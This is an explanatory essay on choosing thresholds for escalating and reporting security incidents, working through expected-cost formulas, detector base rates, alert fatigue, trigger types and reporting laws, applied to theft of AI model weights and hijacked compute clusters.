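A security team that sees forty failed logins has to decide whether to escalate before it knows what caused them. Any threshold for escalating will flag some harmless events and miss some intrusions, and a simple calculation can balance the two kinds of error.

Let p be the probability that an event is a real intrusion. F is the cost of a needless escalation, including staff time and interrupted work. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra damage that an intruder does because nobody escalated. If the team escalates, it wastes F whenever the event is harmless, so the average waste is (1 − p)F. If the team does nothing, it loses M whenever the intrusion is real, so the average loss is pM. Escalating is cheaper when

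pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

With F at €100,000 and M at €5 million, the threshold is 100,000/5,100,000, or about 2%. At exactly that probability, 50 of every 51 escalations would be needless, and the policy would still break even. A team that escalates only when it is fairly sure is therefore using far too high a threshold, unless it believes that a miss costs no more than a false alarm.

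### What one alert means, and what two mean

The formula needs a probability, and an alert from a detector doesn't directly provide one. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million events, the results are:

| | Hostile events | Harmless events | Chance that one of these events is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
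| All events | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One detector raises an alert | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors both raise an alert | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

When a detector catches 95% of intrusions but also flags 1% of harmless events, only 0.9% of its alerts are real, because harmless events far outnumber hostile ones. A single alert therefore falls below the 2% threshold, but two independent alerts raise the probability of an intrusion to many times that threshold.

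Two detectors are independent here if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. For example, one might check where a login came from, and the other how much data the account then read.

Now suppose that both detectors react to the same backup program, so every false alarm from the first also sets off the second. All 9,999 harmless events then raise two alerts, as do about 90 hostile ones. The chance that such an event is hostile is still about 0.9%, so the second alert adds no information. Partial overlap also makes the second alert much less informative. If half of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that always triggers the second, the chance that an event with two alerts is hostile is only about 1.8%, still below the threshold.

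One program with an outdated password could have produced all forty failed logins, so they shouldn't be counted as forty separate pieces of evidence. The team should look for details that this explanation doesn't fit. A broken program would normally keep trying the same username, so forty different usernames would be much stronger evidence of an attack than forty attempts on one account.

The two cluster intrusions are a different case because staff have confirmed both, so the probability of a real intrusion is already close to 100%. The shared credential matters because it shows that the team's response in March left that means of access open. That should raise the severity grade in May even though the damage is the same as before.

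### Costs that nobody knows

A company can estimate F from its own records of past escalations. M is much harder to estimate, particularly for stolen weights, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If F stays at €100,000, the threshold is about 9% when a miss costs €1 million and 0.1% when it costs €100 million.

The company doesn't always need an exact figure, though. Two independent alerts, at 47%, justify escalation anywhere in that range. One alert, at 0.9%, justifies it only if a miss costs more than about €10.5 million, so the company only has to decide whether the loss would be above or below that amount. It would clearly be below for a weekend of stolen computing time, and almost certainly above for the weights of a leading model, given what such models cost to train.

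The formula compares acting now with doing nothing, but a team can also wait for more evidence. Waiting is riskier when the loss is irreversible. On a hijacked cluster, waiting an hour loses an hour of computing time. At a weight store, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours. A second detector that runs once a day would confirm the theft after it was complete, so requiring two alerts at the weight store works only if the second arrives within minutes.

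The formula also assumes that the company cares only about average cost. It therefore treats twenty losses of €5 million the same as one loss of €100 million, although the single loss might bankrupt a small developer. For model weights, it makes sense to override the calculation and escalate any confirmed unauthorised access at once.

A company's estimate of M also normally covers only its own losses. If a thief uses a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the damage may fall on other people. Suppose a miss costs the developer €5 million but costs society as a whole €500 million. The developer would sensibly choose a threshold of 2%, while the public would want 0.02%. Regulators therefore have a good reason to take an interest in a company's internal threshold, even though it might look like a private business decision.

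### Limited staff and alert fatigue

At a low enough threshold, the team would have to escalate every alert. If the million events in the table are one year's activity, escalating all 10,094 alerts from one detector would waste about €1 billion a year on false alarms, which no security team could afford. F would also rise above €100,000, because each escalation would take people away from others.

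Cheaper first steps solve part of this problem, since each step has its own F. If checking an alert takes an analyst a day and costs €1,000, and a miss costs €5 million, the threshold for that check is about 0.02%. A single alert easily passes this threshold, so the team can check every alert and fully escalate only the few that still look suspicious. A less thorough check justifies a higher threshold. If it finds only half of the real intrusions, the threshold roughly doubles to 0.04%.

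Even so, 10,094 days of checking would keep about 46 analysts busy all year. A large cloud company might employ that many, but most AI developers probably wouldn't assign that many to one detector. An automatic response can take even less work. For example, the weight store could block large outgoing transfers for an hour after an alert, which would interrupt some legitimate work but give an analyst time to look.

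People also get worse at checking alerts when nearly all of them are harmless. Security teams call this alert fatigue, and it may have played a part in OpenAI's decision of June 27, 2026. In the example, a single detector catches 95 of the 100 intrusions, while requiring two independent alerts catches about 90. If tired analysts dismiss one in ten of the single detector's real alerts, they catch only about 86. The two-alert rule produces 190 alerts a year, and a team that handles each one properly still catches about 90. The single detector loses its advantage once its analysts dismiss more than about one real alert in twenty.

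A company can measure this by putting realistic test intrusions into the queue without telling the analysts. If they miss many of the tests, lowering the threshold further will probably make things worse, and the company needs either fewer false alarms or more analysts.

Compared with escalating every alert, requiring two alerts saves about €990 million in needless escalations but misses about five more intrusions. That is well worth it if each miss costs €5 million, but not if each costs more than about €208 million, which is conceivable for the weights of a leading model.

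### Four kinds of trigger

Few analysts will calculate a probability at three in the morning. Companies therefore turn their thresholds into triggers, which are simple conditions for escalating.

| Trigger | Example | First escalation in the series | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 50 failed logins from one network in a day | None | An intruder who knows the number can stay below it |
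| Time window | Two incidents with the same cause within six months | May 10 | The first incident never sets it off |
| Asset | Any suspicious activity at the weight store | January 11 | It ignores the cluster, and it can produce many false alarms |
| Judgement | An analyst thinks the activity looks deliberate | January 11 or March 1, depending on the analyst | Two analysts may disagree, or both may be tired |

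A count is easy to automate and audit, but the forty logins show how arbitrary it is. With a limit of 50 a day, they trigger no alarm. An intruder who knew the limit could make 49 attempts a day for 30 days, 1,470 in total, without triggering one either. The 95% detection rate in the example wouldn't hold against such an intruder, because the company measured it on people who weren't trying to avoid the detector.

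The attackers that AI developers worry about can be this patient. The Code's glossary describes serious attackers outside governments as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A daily limit would barely slow them down. A company can add a monthly limit and keep both numbers secret, although an insider might know them. It can also check some quiet days at random. If the team checks 5% of days and an attacker is active on 30, there is a 79% chance that the team checks at least one active day. The analyst would still have to recognise the activity as hostile.

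Time windows suit thefts of computing time because each theft does limited damage and the repetition is informative. A 60-day window, however, would have missed the second cluster intrusion, which came after 70 days. A longer window catches intruders who wait longer between intrusions, but it also combines more unrelated incidents unless the trigger requires a shared cause, such as the same credential.

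The asset trigger is the best of the four for weights. The European Commission's regulation already describes sorting assets by sensitivity and risk level, so a cloud provider should know which systems need the trigger. A miss at the weight store costs more, and a suspicious event there is also more likely to be hostile if few people have any reason to connect to it. If 1 event in 1,000 there is hostile, instead of 1 in 10,000, a single alert means an almost 9% chance that the event is hostile, which is enough to escalate even with M at €5 million. The list of assets is difficult to keep up to date because weights also sit on training clusters and test machines, and an intruder will choose a copy that isn't on the list.

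Judgement is the only trigger that works for events nobody expected, such as a message board run by AI agents, but it is also the easiest to get wrong under pressure. A sensible arrangement is to let any analyst escalate on judgement alone, but to require a written reason and a second person's agreement to dismiss an asset or time-window trigger. Poor judgement can still cause a needless escalation, but one tired person can't overrule a fixed trigger.

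In the invented series, the company would open a file on January 11 because the logins targeted the weight store. An analyst would spend a day on them and perhaps find nothing. In March the team would confirm an intrusion and, if it responded properly, cancel the credential, which would prevent the May intrusion. If the team didn't cancel it, managers would become involved on May 10 because of the time window. By June 7 the managers would already have a file on the weight store and reason to suspect a persistent intruder.

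### Applying the formula to reports

The same reasoning applies to reports to an authority, where F is the harm from a needless report and M is the harm from leaving officials uninformed. Laws imply a probability through their wording without stating one. The standard for European cloud providers is a "reasonable degree of certainty", while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only a "reasonable belief".

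Neither text gives a number. If a company understood reasonable certainty as 90%, the formula would imply that a missed report does only a ninth as much harm as a needless one, which is hard to defend for stolen weights. A thief needs only a few hours to copy a model, so waiting for certainty is risky even if, as officials might argue, it usually takes only a few days and avoids mistaken reports that can damage a company's reputation.

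Arnold and Llerena propose that laws define reportable events broadly when the reporting requirements are light, and narrowly when they are more burdensome. The formula supports this. If a short notice costs €2,000 and a missed report costs €5 million, the notice is worthwhile once the probability reaches about 0.04%. A full report that costs €100,000 is worthwhile only once the probability reaches 2%.

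These figures leave out the burden on the officials who read the notices. Officials who receive thousands of them will suffer from alert fatigue, as security teams do. Periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena also favour, would reduce the number of urgent messages. They would suit the January logins well, because officials could compare quarterly counts from several developers without having to react to each attempt.

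Arnold and Llerena suggest that even an event like the attack on Hugging Face could have a more relaxed deadline, so that the company can concentrate on limiting the damage. A later deadline is reasonable for the detailed report to a government, but not for the warning to the victim. A law could require the company to send anyone affected a short warning within a day, and allow several weeks for the full report.

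Someone also needs to check the thresholds companies set for themselves. Illinois comes closest to requiring this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must explain how the developers identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An auditor could ask what the threshold is, how the company chose it and how often staff ignored it. But a theft of weights that has injured nobody isn't normally a critical safety incident under Illinois law, so a developer could argue that this part of the audit doesn't cover its threshold for the weight store. The auditor would then have to rely on the framework's separate section on protecting unreleased weights, which wouldn't cover a model the company already sells.
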